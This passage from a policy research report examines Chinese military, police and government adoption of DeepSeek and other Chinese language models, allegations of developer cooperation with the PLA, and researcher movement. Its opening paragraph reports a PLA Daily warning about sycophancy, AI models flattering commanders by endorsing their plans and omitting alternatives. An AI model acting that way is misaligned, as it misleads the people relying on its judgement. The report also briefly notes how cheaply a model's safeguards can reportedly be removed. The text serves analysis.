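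In June 2026 PLA Daily raised a newer concern, sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. It comes partly from training on human ratings, because people often give higher marks to answers that agree with them. A commander who already favors an attack might ask a model to assess the plan and get a well-written endorsement that leaves out the alternatives. The newspaper called this a "severe threat" and warned of miscalculations, losses and collateral damage (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). Recorded Future had pointed to the related risk that a model trained to respect Communist Party ideology could make intelligence analysis less objective.

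The PLA kept requesting language models after most of these criticisms appeared. Militaries are supposed to worry about new equipment, so the criticisms don't mean that the PLA is about to give up on the models. But the doubts help explain why so many of the known requests are for offices, research and training, where a bad answer does less damage than it would in battle.

### How a request can bypass the developer

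The May 2026 request is a good test of how much the PLA needs from the developers, because it names four of them. The unit wanted models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to work entirely on an internal network. All four companies have published weights. The work could go like this:

1. Someone downloads the models on a computer with an internet connection.
2. A technician checks the files for malicious code and carries them to the internal network on a disk.
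3. Engineers install the models on local servers and connect them to the unit's documents and programming tools.
4. If a model does badly at some task, the engineers train it further on the unit's own examples.
5. When a developer publishes a better version, someone downloads that and starts again.

This would be the first level of access if the unit's own staff did the work, and the second if an integrator did. Nobody at Moonshot would need to know about the unit in either case.

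American companies use the same models in much the same way. Airbnb told the House committees that it ran customized versions of Qwen on computers in the United States for customer support. Both Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer or made a commercial agreement with one, IANS reports. A PLA integrator, like Airbnb, can presumably build a working product on Qwen without Alibaba's help.

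Some newer Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the foreword to the joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee. A large integrator that obeyed such a license would have to contact the developer, though the developer might still not learn which customer the model was for.

The third level, a contract with the developer, would leave different evidence, such as a requirement for support from the company that trained the model, or an award notice naming Alibaba or one of its subsidiaries. IANS mentions no such evidence for any of the five notices, and the committees presented their allegations about military visits to Zhipu separately from the purchasing records. Direct help would be useful, since the people who built a model know best how to correct its faults, but the unit could do a lot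 without it.

This route works only as long as the companies keep publishing good models. If Beijing used export controls to keep the best models from foreigners, the weights could no longer be public, and the unit would have to get them directly from the companies.

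## DeepSeek in policing, state security and government offices

Civilian offices adopted DeepSeek faster and much more openly than the PLA did. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. By early February, the Shenzhen district of Longgang had connected the model to systems that serve more than 20,000 civil servants, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Most known uses since then involve paperwork or answering questions from the public. The police want to use it more ambitiously, but the evidence for such uses is mainly plans and pilots.

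### City and provincial governments

Shenzhen opened R1 to all its agencies on February 16, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025). Two days later its Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees". A Futian official quoted by Human Resources Online said these assistants cannot make decisions independently and that a human supervisor is responsible for each one. Beijing's city government followed on March 4 with a tool that helps companies register and fill in forms. Guiyang used DeepSeek for a chatbot, a complaints hotline and an emergency dispatch system that can suggest first aid.

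The Chinese think tank Zhiding found that 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March 2025, according to Thome (2025), *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. China has about 360 governments at the provincial level and the level below it, so this would be roughly one in five within seven weeks. "Fully deployed" is probably an overstatement, since seven weeks is little time to connect a model to every department's files. The central government had not announced any adoption of its own. No comparable count seems to have appeared since, so it is hard to say how many of these projects lasted.

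In March 2026 Futian district launched a second version of its AI assistants, built around a local adaptation of OpenClaw, an open-source program that breaks a task into steps and uses a language model to carry them out. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that the new assistants can check seven types of documents for a health permit within minutes, a job that used to take up to a working day. The article does not name the underlying language model, which may still be DeepSeek or a replacement.

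In March 2025 Quanzhou's digital government office set out a program with DeepSeek in its title. It planned five office pilots by September 2025, a citywide AI platform by the end of 2026 and general use by the end of 2027. One pilot would process simple applications without human involvement. Xiamen published a list of more than 100 AI uses it wanted, with contact details, presumably so that AI companies could make sales pitches. Xiamen recommended DeepSeek in only a few entries, according to CSET, which translated the list.

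In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, written with the country's main planning agency. The guidelines describe 13 kinds of use and limit models to a "supportive" role. Under the guidelines, county governments should normally share the system of the government above them instead of building their own. The two agencies recommended no particular model. They also warned against chasing novelty and forcing staff to use AI, which suggests that some local governments had been doing both.

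### Hospitals, legal offices and state-owned firms

Hospitals are the best-documented users. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* reviewed the websites and WeChat accounts of China's top 100 hospitals and found 58 DeepSeek deployments at 48 of them, the first on February 10, 2025. The review also covered 27 studies of DeepSeek in medicine, but none tested a version that a hospital had installed, so there is little evidence on whether these deployments helped patients.

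Another review, *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, lists the PLA General Hospital among DeepSeek's users, which supports FDD's report about military hospitals. The hospital runs R1 on Huawei's Ascend hardware and keeps its data in-house.

There is less evidence on courts. In February 2025, the state newspaper Global Times reported that prosecutors in some places were using DeepSeek to assess ranges for sentences and fines. It also reported a claim by a justice bureau in Zhanjiang that it had tripled the efficiency of its case distribution with the model. A justice bureau is a government office that handles matters such as legal aid and mediation, not a court.

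Nobody seems to have counted the state-owned firms that use DeepSeek. Besides AVIC's aircraft designers, one early example is Ningbo Zhoushan Port, whose operator is state-owned. Thome writes that three weeks after R1's release, the port reported using DeepSeek to recognize cargo, vehicles and customs seals at its gates. As with Landship's satellite images, a separate model must have done the image recognition.

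### The police

Police have described putting DeepSeek to modest uses. In Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing, residents can ask a DeepSeek-based service on WeChat how to replace an identity card or what to do about a car blocking theirs. An officer told Yongchuan's local newspaper in April 2025 that queues at the counter had fallen by nearly 40 percent. A police station in Nanchang used DeepSeek to look up the law during a family's argument over housing, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek: A Tool Tuned for Social Governance* (2025). Chengdu's police went further and connected the model to their data centers, though it is unclear what they used it for.

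Cheung and Lau conclude that police mostly use DeepSeek to draft documents and do other basic tasks. This is plausible, but their source, Minxin Pei's book *The Sentinel State*, came out in 2024, before R1 existed, so it can't show how officers use DeepSeek. The book can support their point that local policing still relies on a lot of human labor.

Purchasing documents from Shanghai give a better idea of what a large police force wants from language models. For one project, the Shanghai police asked for a system to analyze every emergency call, which would:

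1. extract the people, addresses and vehicles in each report;
2. search the previous 180 days for other calls involving the same person or place;
3. label people in eight categories, including potentially troubled teenagers, heavy drinkers, gamblers and people who have threatened revenge;
4. score the risk and send a report to the district police, who would check it and decide what to do.

The police wanted at least 1,000 results a day. Language models are well suited to the first step because call reports are short, ordinary text. It is less clear that they can tell which heavy drinkers are dangerous. As with the PLA's tenders, it is also unclear whether anyone has built the system. The same project includes a robot that answers calls about badly parked cars, which would be much easier to get working.

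A second project, a 2026 upgrade of Shanghai's case-management system, requires a legal language model that can summarize cases, find contradictions between interview records, draft documents and suggest penalties. It would also monitor the police, for example by flagging officers who seize a company's assets for profit. The requirements for the emergency-call system and the legal model do not name DeepSeek or any other developer's model. Police demand for language models therefore extends beyond DeepSeek, and a search for "DeepSeek" would miss both projects.

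Video analysis is still mostly at the pilot stage. Cheung and Lau describe police adding DeepSeek to surveillance systems that analyze faces, vehicles and crowds in real time. DeepSeek probably searches or summarizes what other models recognize. Other companies are more prominent in this market. According to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which summarizes a Financial Times review of procurement documents, local authorities are upgrading millions of old cameras with models from Hikvision and Huawei. The upgrades followed a 2024 directive issued after a series of violent attacks.

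Police journals make the boldest claims. One article praises DeepSeek's ability to find emerging trouble spots by combining data on traffic, online behavior and demographics. Another, in the journal of a Guangzhou police college, calls it a source of "new-type public security combat power". Qiwen Lin's *How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work* (2025) recommends it as a remedy for slow responses and inefficient service. Judging by Cheung and Lau's account, the first two articles promote DeepSeek more than they measure its performance, and they are poor evidence that it has predicted a crime or a protest.

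Surveillance can deter people even when its predictions are poor. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told The New York Times, in *China's security state sells an AI dream* (2025), that people who believe they are being watched will think twice about doing anything the government might dislike. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), finds that the Chinese Communist Party is using language models to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it spreads. Language models are better suited to censorship than to forecasting crime, because censorship consists largely of reading and classifying text.

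### The Ministry of State Security

There is almost no public evidence on whether the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, uses DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau's study covers the military and the police but reports nothing about the ministry. Someone there has probably tried the model, since its weights are free and an intelligence agency could use it to translate and summarize large amounts of foreign text, but this is only a guess based on motive and opportunity.

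The lack of public evidence is a weak guide to whether the ministry uses DeepSeek. The ministry has little reason to publicize its purchases, and downloading a model leaves no contract. The October 2025 guidelines deal mainly with unclassified work and leave classified systems to the national secrecy authorities. Missing evidence has also been a poor guide to DeepSeek's use before. In late March 2025 Thome wrote that there was no evidence of DeepSeek being used for surveillance or military purposes, but a PLA unit had requested it by name that same month, and Chengdu's police had already connected it to their data. Leaked files from one of the ministry's contractors would probably reveal more than any search of public tenders.

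### How the models reach government offices

Government offices that adopt DeepSeek's models seldom deal with the company itself. Zhuhai worked with Kingsoft Cloud, a private cloud company, and the local branch of the state-owned carrier China Telecom to install the full R1 model, according to SMM's *Zhuhai Launches DeepSeek Large Model for Government Affairs and Hotline Services* (2025). A local telecom company helped build the Yongchuan police service. Quanzhou planned to run the model on its government cloud and also to let suppliers bring in machines with DeepSeek preinstalled.

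These models usually run on the government extranet, which connects public offices for unclassified work. China Daily's *Ordos data bureau deploys DeepSeek-R1 model* (2025) reports that R1 runs entirely inside this network in Ordos, with no uploads to the internet.

Purchasing rules favor Chinese technology in several ways. The oldest is Xinchuang (信创), short for "information technology application innovation", a framework for replacing foreign technology. It includes 100 Trust. Shanghai's upgraded case-management system, for example, has to work with Chinese processors, operating systems and databases. The October 2025 guidelines add a rule for AI models. For common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents, offices should use only products that have been tested in the market and registered with the internet regulator.

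Since January 1, 2026, domestic products have also had a 20 percent price advantage in competitive government purchasing. Evaluators reduce a domestic bid by a fifth before comparing it with a foreign one, so a Chinese server priced at 1.25 million yuan ties with a foreign server at 1 million, a 25 percent margin that China Briefing's *New Procurement Rules Favor “Made in China”* also gives. According to SESEC's *China to Grant 20% Price Edge for Domestic Goods in Government Procurement*, a product qualifies if it is made in China, and assembling components into a new product there can be enough, so a foreign company with a Chinese factory might also benefit.

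The price rule has limited effect on AI purchases. In July 2026 the Shanghai police invited bids for 3.5 million yuan of data work and marked the contract as a service to which the domestic-product standard did not apply. The standard may also not apply when a city pays for access to a model instead of buying a server. None of these rules gives DeepSeek an advantage over Alibaba or Zhipu, whose models are also Chinese.

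Political encouragement probably explains more of the early rush. The premier's March 2025 report to the legislature called for the wide use of large models. A district official in Shaanxi said that adopting AI was "not optional but mandatory", and a county Party secretary in Guangxi ordered officials to download DeepSeek. The Jamestown essay warns that some local projects may be more symbolic than substantive, because they let officials show they are carrying out central policy. By March 2026 interest had shifted, and Longgang district, which had been so quick to install DeepSeek, was offering free help with setting up OpenClaw.

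### What Beijing gains from all this

China's government has some reason to want DeepSeek to survive, because government hospitals and hotlines use its models. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems and stop buying its products. China's foreign ministry criticized the ban in October, a day after the order became public, according to the AP story *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). This criticism is weak evidence that Beijing values DeepSeek more than other Chinese companies, because it also objected when the Pentagon listed Alibaba and others.

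The dependence on DeepSeek is also weaker than the number of users suggests. If DeepSeek closed, the copy in Ordos would keep running, and the city could later switch to Qwen. Peking University First Hospital already uses a Qwen model alongside DeepSeek's. Beijing needs at least one Chinese company to keep publishing good models, but that company does not have to be DeepSeek.

These offices also have little power over DeepSeek as customers. An office with a free copy of R1 may be paying only Kingsoft Cloud or China Telecom, in which case it can't threaten to stop paying DeepSeek. This could change, because the October 2025 guidelines encourage arrangements in which companies run the systems and governments pay according to use. If DeepSeek ran such systems itself, provincial governments could become important customers, and losing one might mean losing all the counties below it. China Telecom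 was installing DeepSeek for Zhuhai more than a year before it invested in the company. A carrier that sells a model to city governments has a commercial reason to own part of the developer, whether or not Beijing wants control.

Regulation has given the state a more direct influence on the models. The Jamestown essay found that DeepSeek's answers still favored the Party's version of events after programmers had removed the code that censored them. Retrained copies repeated the official line that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. The essay attributes this partly to Chinese rules on training data. If that is right, the state has shaped what developers build without owning shares in them. But those rules would apply to DeepSeek even if no government office used it, and influencing what a model says about Taiwan gives the state far less control than deciding how a lab spends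 its computing power would.

Nearly all of these offices are at the first or second of the five levels of access, which gives them no say over the lab. Stronger evidence of control would be a ministry receiving a model before its release, or a developer delaying a product or reassigning its researchers at a government department's request.

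## Alleged direct cooperation between AI developers and the military

The PLA's use of a company's model does not show that the company helped. But between January 2024 and November 2026, a newspaper, American officials and two congressional committees linked Baidu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu directly to the Chinese military. The claim about Baidu was based on a published paper that, read closely, does not support it. The claims about the other three are harder to check because most of the evidence is secret.

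### Baidu and a PLA university

On January 12, 2024, a Hong Kong newspaper reported that a PLA laboratory had "forged a physical link" between its own AI system and two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell 11.5 percent on the next trading day, reducing the company's market value by about HK$36 billion ($4.6 billion). An AP story in Newsday attributed the drop to investors' fear that the US government would sanction Baidu as it had Huawei.

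The newspaper's only source, a December 2023 paper by Sun Yifeng and colleagues at the PLA's Information Engineering University, does not describe a physical link between Ernie and a military AI system. Such a link would have implied Baidu's cooperation, because Ernie ran on Baidu's servers at the time and the laboratory could not have downloaded it. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, a newsletter article that quotes the Chinese text at length, points out that there was no military AI system to connect. Sun's team was proposing a design for one, which they called a preliminary idea.

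Their experiments consisted of three prompts:

1. They gave Ernie a list of American and Libyan forces and asked how American aircraft would carry out an attack.
2. They asked Ernie how Libya should respond.
3. They gave Spark a map from the 1991 Gulf War and asked what several of the armies would do next.

The Libyan scenario was the American air attack of 1986, though the newspaper placed it in 2011. Ernie's training data probably included accounts of the attack, so a correct answer would not show that the model could predict a new battle. Its answers were also not very useful. It suggested putting Libya's air defense missiles around the places the Americans were likely to attack, and Sun's team complained that its suggestions were too general.

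The day after the story appeared, Baidu told the newspaper that it had no affiliation with the university and no knowledge of the project, and that the researchers would have used the public version of Ernie, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models*. The newspaper later changed "forged a physical link" to "tested its AI system on". On Monday Baidu added that it "does not provide any customized services to the military", according to TechNode's *Baidu denies report of partnership with Chinese military organizations* (2024). Taken literally, this does not rule out Baidu selling the military a standard product.

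The analyst Richard Windsor called the connection "tenuous at best" in Mobile World Live's *Baidu denies military AI connection*, and argued that the owners of public models have no control over who uses them. Baidu had more control over Ernie than a developer has over an open-weight model, because it could read the prompts and close an account. But Ernie had more than 100 million users, so Baidu was unlikely to notice three questions about past wars.

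### The State Department official and DeepSeek

In June 2025 an anonymous senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said this support went "above and beyond open-source access" to the company's models, according to the Taipei Times (2025) version of the story.

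As evidence, the official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in purchasing records of the PLA and organizations tied to the defense industry. Reuters could not verify the number, and even if it is correct, a mention in a purchasing record does not mean DeepSeek was the supplier. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, but did not name an institution or describe the services. This would be the third of the five levels of access, a direct arrangement with the developer.

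DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its privacy practices or its chips, and the story contains no reply from the company on the military claim.

The official also claimed, with some independent support, that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of Nvidia's H100 chips despite the American export ban. Three other people told Reuters that the company had H100s obtained after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 that a rival's chief executive had suggested, according to Pakistan Today's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*. Nvidia replied that its review had found only lawfully acquired H800s. The official may therefore have been well informed about DeepSeek but exaggerated the scale of what it did, and the same could be true of the military claim.

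Two months earlier, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) had listed key findings about censorship, American users' data and smuggled chips, but it too had none about help for the PLA. The State Department may have had intelligence that the committee lacked or could not publish, or the official may have used "support" loosely.

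Later research has confirmed the military's demand for AI, but not that developers provided services to it. The House committees received classified briefings during their seven-month investigation, but according to IANS, the purchasing records they published showed only what the military wanted to buy.

### The White House memo on Alibaba

The accusation against Alibaba is broader. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused the company of providing technical support for Chinese military "operations" against American targets. The memo drew on declassified top-secret intelligence, according to The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US, FT reports*. It contained three main allegations:

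- Alibaba gave the government and the PLA access to customer data, including IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records.
- It provided them with "different AI-related services".
- Employees told the military about "zero-day" vulnerabilities, software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

Only the second allegation is about AI, and it is very vague. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so an "AI-related service" could be an ordinary subscription that any company can buy. It could also mean that Alibaba's engineers adapted Qwen for a PLA unit, or gave the unit a model that nobody else had. These possibilities range from the third level of access to the fourth. The third allegation is also ambiguous, because employees might have passed on the vulnerabilities without the company's approval.

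The memo did not identify the targets, according to Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025), and the Financial Times could not verify the claims. Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025) reports that Alibaba called them "complete nonsense" and that a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called them "a complete distortion of facts". Alibaba also told AFP that the article's "assertions and innuendos" were completely false (TRT World). These denials are broader than Baidu's but less informative, because Baidu offered a specific innocent explanation that outsiders could compare with the paper, while Alibaba had no published evidence to explain.

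The politics surrounding the memo also make it hard to judge. The memo was dated November 1, shortly after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, according to Barchart's *White House memo alleges Alibaba aided Chinese military cyber operations*. Someone who disliked the resulting trade truce would have had a motive to leak the memo to a newspaper. Trivium China wondered whether Washington was looking for a reason to act against Chinese companies that publish open models. But officials suspected Alibaba before the summit. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) reports that the Pentagon told Congress on October 7 that the company belonged on its list of Chinese military companies.

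Two days after the story, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said that Alibaba "has no choice" but to give the Party sensitive data and information on vulnerabilities. He based this on Alibaba's obligations under Chinese law, which are a reason to think that Beijing could demand such help but are not additional evidence that Alibaba gave it.

No one appears to have publicly released the underlying intelligence since then. The Pentagon's listing of Alibaba in June 2026 and the company's lawsuit have prolonged the dispute, but a listing can rest on grounds other than those in the memo.

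### Visits to Zhipu's headquarters

The House committees made the newest allegation in their November 2026 report, writing that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The PLA created this force in 2024 when it broke up the Strategic Support Force, the branch that Sun Yifeng's university belonged to. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare.

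The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. American intelligence agencies generally use this phrase for a judgment that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for high confidence, though the committees may not have applied exactly the same standard. They did not say what the visitors discussed, and IANS reports no response from Zhipu.

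The public evidence is also very short. The table of contents of the House Homeland Security Committee's report lists the annex on Zhipu and the next annex on the same page. A separate classified annex may explain how the committees identified the visitors. Without that explanation, it is hard to rule out that they mistook a former officer or a contractor's employee for a member of the bureau. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force* describes the force's technical reconnaissance bureaus as divided into offices and sections. If the 1st Bureau is similar, a visitor's membership in it would not show whether he wrote attack software or bought office computers.

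A hacking unit would have good reason to be interested in Zhipu. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called the company's newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. But the bureau could download that model like anyone else, and the committees estimate that removing its safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing power. Repeated visits would make more sense if the bureau wanted something it could not download, such as engineering help or an early look at the next model, if Zhipu was trying to sell it something, or if the bureau was checking the company's security.

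Four of the co-founders of Zhipu (also called Z.AI) also took part in research partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, says has "very strong ties" to China's Ministry of State Security. EconoTimes reported this in *Four Z.AI Founders Joined Research Partly Funded by Institute Flagged by MI5* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg investigation. MI5's alert about the institute did not mention Zhipu or the project. The ministry is a civilian agency, so this link has little bearing on the visits by people from the PLA.

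### How the cases compare

The table ranks the cases by the strength of the evidence that the developer itself took part, starting with the strongest.

| Developer | Type of evidence | Level of access alleged | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Inference from contact | Not stated | The committees report visits by people linked to a PLA cyber unit |
| Alibaba | Assertion based on intelligence | 3 or higher | The allegations, without the evidence behind them |
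| DeepSeek | Assertion by an anonymous official | 3 | PLA units want its models, which they can get at level 1 or 2 |
| Baidu | Public document | 3 or higher, if the "physical link" had existed | PLA researchers typed questions into a public chatbot |

Zhipu ranks first because the committees named a unit, a place and a month, and stated how confident they were. However, they claimed the least, since a "channel" could be anything from a sales contact to a joint project. Alibaba ranks slightly above DeepSeek because officials have usually checked a written memo more carefully than an interview, but a reader who distrusts leaked memos could reasonably reverse the order.

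Ranking the claims by the quality of the documents would nearly reverse the order. The claim about Baidu collapsed within days because anyone can read Sun's paper. The claims about Alibaba and Zhipu have lasted longer, partly because outsiders cannot test them.

The three American allegations may not be independent of one another. The State Department, the White House and the committees could all have relied on the same intelligence agencies, so an error in one agency's reporting could affect more than one allegation.

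If the allegations against DeepSeek and Alibaba are true, the PLA can already get services from private developers without owning them, which would support the view that access is enough for the PLA. None of the accusers claims that the PLA directs a developer's research or decides how the developer uses its chips.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Washington could start by publishing a list of the 150 purchasing records. Many of them were probably public when the PLA posted them, so this would reveal little about American spying. An award notice naming DeepSeek or a subsidiary as the supplier would establish a direct contract. If all the records were tenders for DeepSeek-based tools, the official's case would depend entirely on the unnamed research institutions. Releasing the text of the Alibaba memo would also help, particularly if it describes the AI services.

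A paper by PLA researchers and Zhipu engineers about a model they had built together would also be much stronger evidence of cooperation than visits, though a single shared author could reflect a personal connection or an old university job. Everyone who wrote the Sun paper worked for the PLA, as one would expect if Baidu had no part in the project.

The most direct evidence would be a copy of a model from a military network. An investigator could compare its weights with the published ones:

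- If they were identical, the unit could have downloaded the model.
- If they differed slightly, someone had trained the model further, and an integrator or the unit's own staff could have done that.
- If the model did not match or derive from any public release, the developer had probably supplied it, unless someone stole it or the PLA trained it independently.

Early access would produce different evidence, such as PLA test results dated before a model's release. For Zhipu, the useful records would be the agenda of the August meeting, any agreement that followed, and logs showing who used its unreleased models that month.

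## Movement of researchers between military-linked universities and private labs

A researcher who changes jobs can bring know-how to the military from a developer that has no military contract. DeepSeek publishes its weights and technical papers, but these leave out much of what its staff learned, such as which experiments failed. Someone who worked on the model could take that knowledge to a defense laboratory without any agreement between the two institutions. The earlier affiliations of DeepSeek's researchers are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to learn whether any of them later worked for the military.

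### Which universities are military

The National University of Defense Technology is clearly a military school, since it reports to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The seven universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence are harder to classify because they answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees both civilian industries and arms makers. The ministry funds them and has a significant say in choosing their leaders, according to *The Seven Sons of National Defense* (Murphy, 2024). The seven are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University.

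Murphy considers the Seven Sons of National Defence neither civilian universities nor purely military academies. Joske (2019), in *China Defence Universities Tracker*, thinks "defence universities" would be more accurate. The Seven Sons spend about half of their research money on defense, and all seven hold clearance for top-secret weapons work. McFaul and colleagues found that these universities also win many of the PLA's AI contracts.

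Many civilian universities also do defense research. Joske identified more than 160 defense laboratories at these universities, often with names that hide their purpose. For example, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University jointly run a "National Key Laboratory", established by the PLA in 1996, for making microscopic devices. ASPI's tracker lists Peking University as high risk and as holding secret-level clearance. The Stockholm research institute ISDP (2026) concedes that separating official defense laboratories from others that do defense research may be "a semantic exercise".

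Membership in the Seven Sons is partly a historical accident. The original 1961 list included Shanghai Jiao Tong and the forerunner of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC). Both later dropped off, but 16.4 percent of UESTC's employed graduates in 2017 still went into defense. A narrow definition of "military-linked" therefore misses some important schools, while a broad one includes most of the universities where a Chinese AI company would want to recruit.

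### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

The most detailed study of a Chinese lab's staff is by Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, published by Stanford's Hoover Institution. They traced careers as follows:

1. They collected the names on five DeepSeek papers from January 2024 to February 2025, 223 in all.
2. They looked for each name in OpenAlex, a free catalog of research publications, and found profiles for 211.
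3. They used the affiliations in these profiles to reconstruct where each person had studied or worked. This was possible for 201 people.

Of the 201 researchers, 111 (55 percent) had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes were connected to the most researchers, 53, followed by Peking University with 21, Tsinghua with 16, and Sun Yat-sen and Nanjing universities with 10 each. None of these institutions is one of the Seven Sons or a PLA school, though the Academy is a major supplier of AI to the PLA. Zegart and Johnston were studying competition between China and the United States and did not count ties to the Seven Sons or the military.

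Some of the careers reconstructed in the study look wrong. It lists Zhenda Xie, a member of DeepSeek's core team, as having spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an optics society. Asia Times places Xie at Tsinghua from 2018 to 2023, with an internship at Microsoft's research lab in China. OpenAlex probably merged two people with the same name. The study also lists 15 DeepSeek authors as currently affiliated with American institutions, including Boston Children's Hospital, which is an unlikely employer for someone who builds language models in Hangzhou.

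Errors like these add false foreign affiliations, so the true share of all-Chinese careers may well be higher than 55 percent. They would also seriously distort any count of military ties, since a DeepSeek engineer could be credited with the work of a missile designer at Beihang who has the same name.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added two papers and brought the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The percentage excludes the other 85 authors, about a quarter of the total, because their affiliations are unknown.

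The update also suggests that DeepSeek kept most of its core team. Thirty-one people were credited on all five original papers, and 31 were credited on all seven by April 2026. These are the same people unless the stricter rules for inclusion changed who counted. Being credited doesn't prove that they stayed, because a company can credit someone who has already left.

Exiger, a company that sells supply-chain and risk data, reports in *DeepSeek's Deception* that DeepSeek researchers had worked on 396 AI research projects funded by the PLA. In its public summary, Exiger does not say how it matched names, how many people were involved or whether they did the work before joining DeepSeek. A few well-established professors could account for most of the projects. The 211 people in the first Hoover study averaged 61 publications each, or nearly 13,000 in total. If each of Exiger's projects corresponded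 to one publication, they would make up about 3 percent of that total.

Even a correct count for DeepSeek would be a poor guide to other developers. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua, and Alibaba is much older and larger than DeepSeek, so their researchers may have quite different backgrounds.

### How people could carry methods to the military

When a private lab hires a Beihang graduate, knowledge moves from the university to the lab, which does not help the PLA. The new employee may stay in touch with a former professor, but that is very different from working on a weapon.

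There are good numbers for graduates who go straight into defense. Joske found that more than 10,000 Seven Sons graduates a year joined the defense research sector, just under 30 percent of those who found jobs. At Northwestern Polytechnical University the figure was 41 percent, the highest of the seven, according to The Canberra Times' *ANU linked to very high risk Chinese universities*. CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* reports that state-owned defense companies directly hired 6,000 graduates of 29 leading universities in 2019, about three-quarters of them from the Seven Sons. CSET's total is probably lower because it includes only direct hiring by those companies, while Joske counted the wider defense system.

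A national scholarship supports 2,000 students a year, who must work for a defense company or the nuclear weapons program for five years after graduating. But new graduates mostly know what their universities taught them, so they would bring a private lab's methods into defense work only if those methods had already reached their universities.

An experienced researcher who left DeepSeek for a defense institute would bring much more than a new graduate. The graduate statistics cannot show how often this happens because they record people's first jobs after university. Analysts could look for such moves by searching later patents and publications for the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers, matching them by email address and by their names in Chinese characters to avoid the mix-ups in OpenAlex.

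How much a defense institute gained from such a hire would depend on its computing power. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. The PLA laboratory that requested 16 H100s in 2025 would need about 20 years to repeat that training on those chips, assuming the two models of chip run at roughly the same speed. An expert in training very large models would have little to do there, but someone who knew how to adapt a finished model could be useful right away.

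Researchers can share methods through joint laboratories without changing jobs. *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*, published in The Strategist, describes new campus research centers sponsored by China's top technology companies, and ASPI reports rapid growth in centers whose work has both civilian and military uses. A company engineer at one of these centers might share a project with a professor who also has defense funding. But a lot of ordinary computer science has both uses, so the number of centers matters less than what each one is working on.

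Co-authored papers are better evidence because they give names, a subject and a date. The ChatBIT paper had authors from PLA institutes and the Beijing Institute of Technology, but none from a private AI developer. A similar paper co-written by a DeepSeek or Zhipu engineer would be important, but a lack of such papers would prove little because the most sensitive work is unlikely to appear in a journal.

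Interns and people with posts at both a university and a company may be the easiest route to overlook. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's team included current university students. A doctoral student could learn an unpublished technique at the company and use it in a professor's laboratory the next week. According to Asia Times, Microsoft's research lab in China stopped taking interns from eight Chinese universities in early 2023 because of concerns about their links to the PLA. A list of DeepSeek's interns and their academic supervisors would be more useful than another count of its employees' degrees.

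A company can work with a defense university without wanting to help the Chinese military. CSET found that 13 American technology companies set up training programs with the Seven Sons in 2018 and 2019, mainly to train teachers and design courses in subjects such as machine learning. Google, Microsoft and Intel were among the companies that worked with these or other defense-affiliated universities.

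The military can also learn a good deal without meeting anyone from a lab. Cheung and Lau describe the National University of Defense Technology running its own tests of DeepSeek's models. Researchers' moves matter most for knowledge that a developer keeps private. Staff could also share that knowledge in a meeting, which is one reason the alleged military visits to Zhipu are worth investigating.

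### How much a degree reveals

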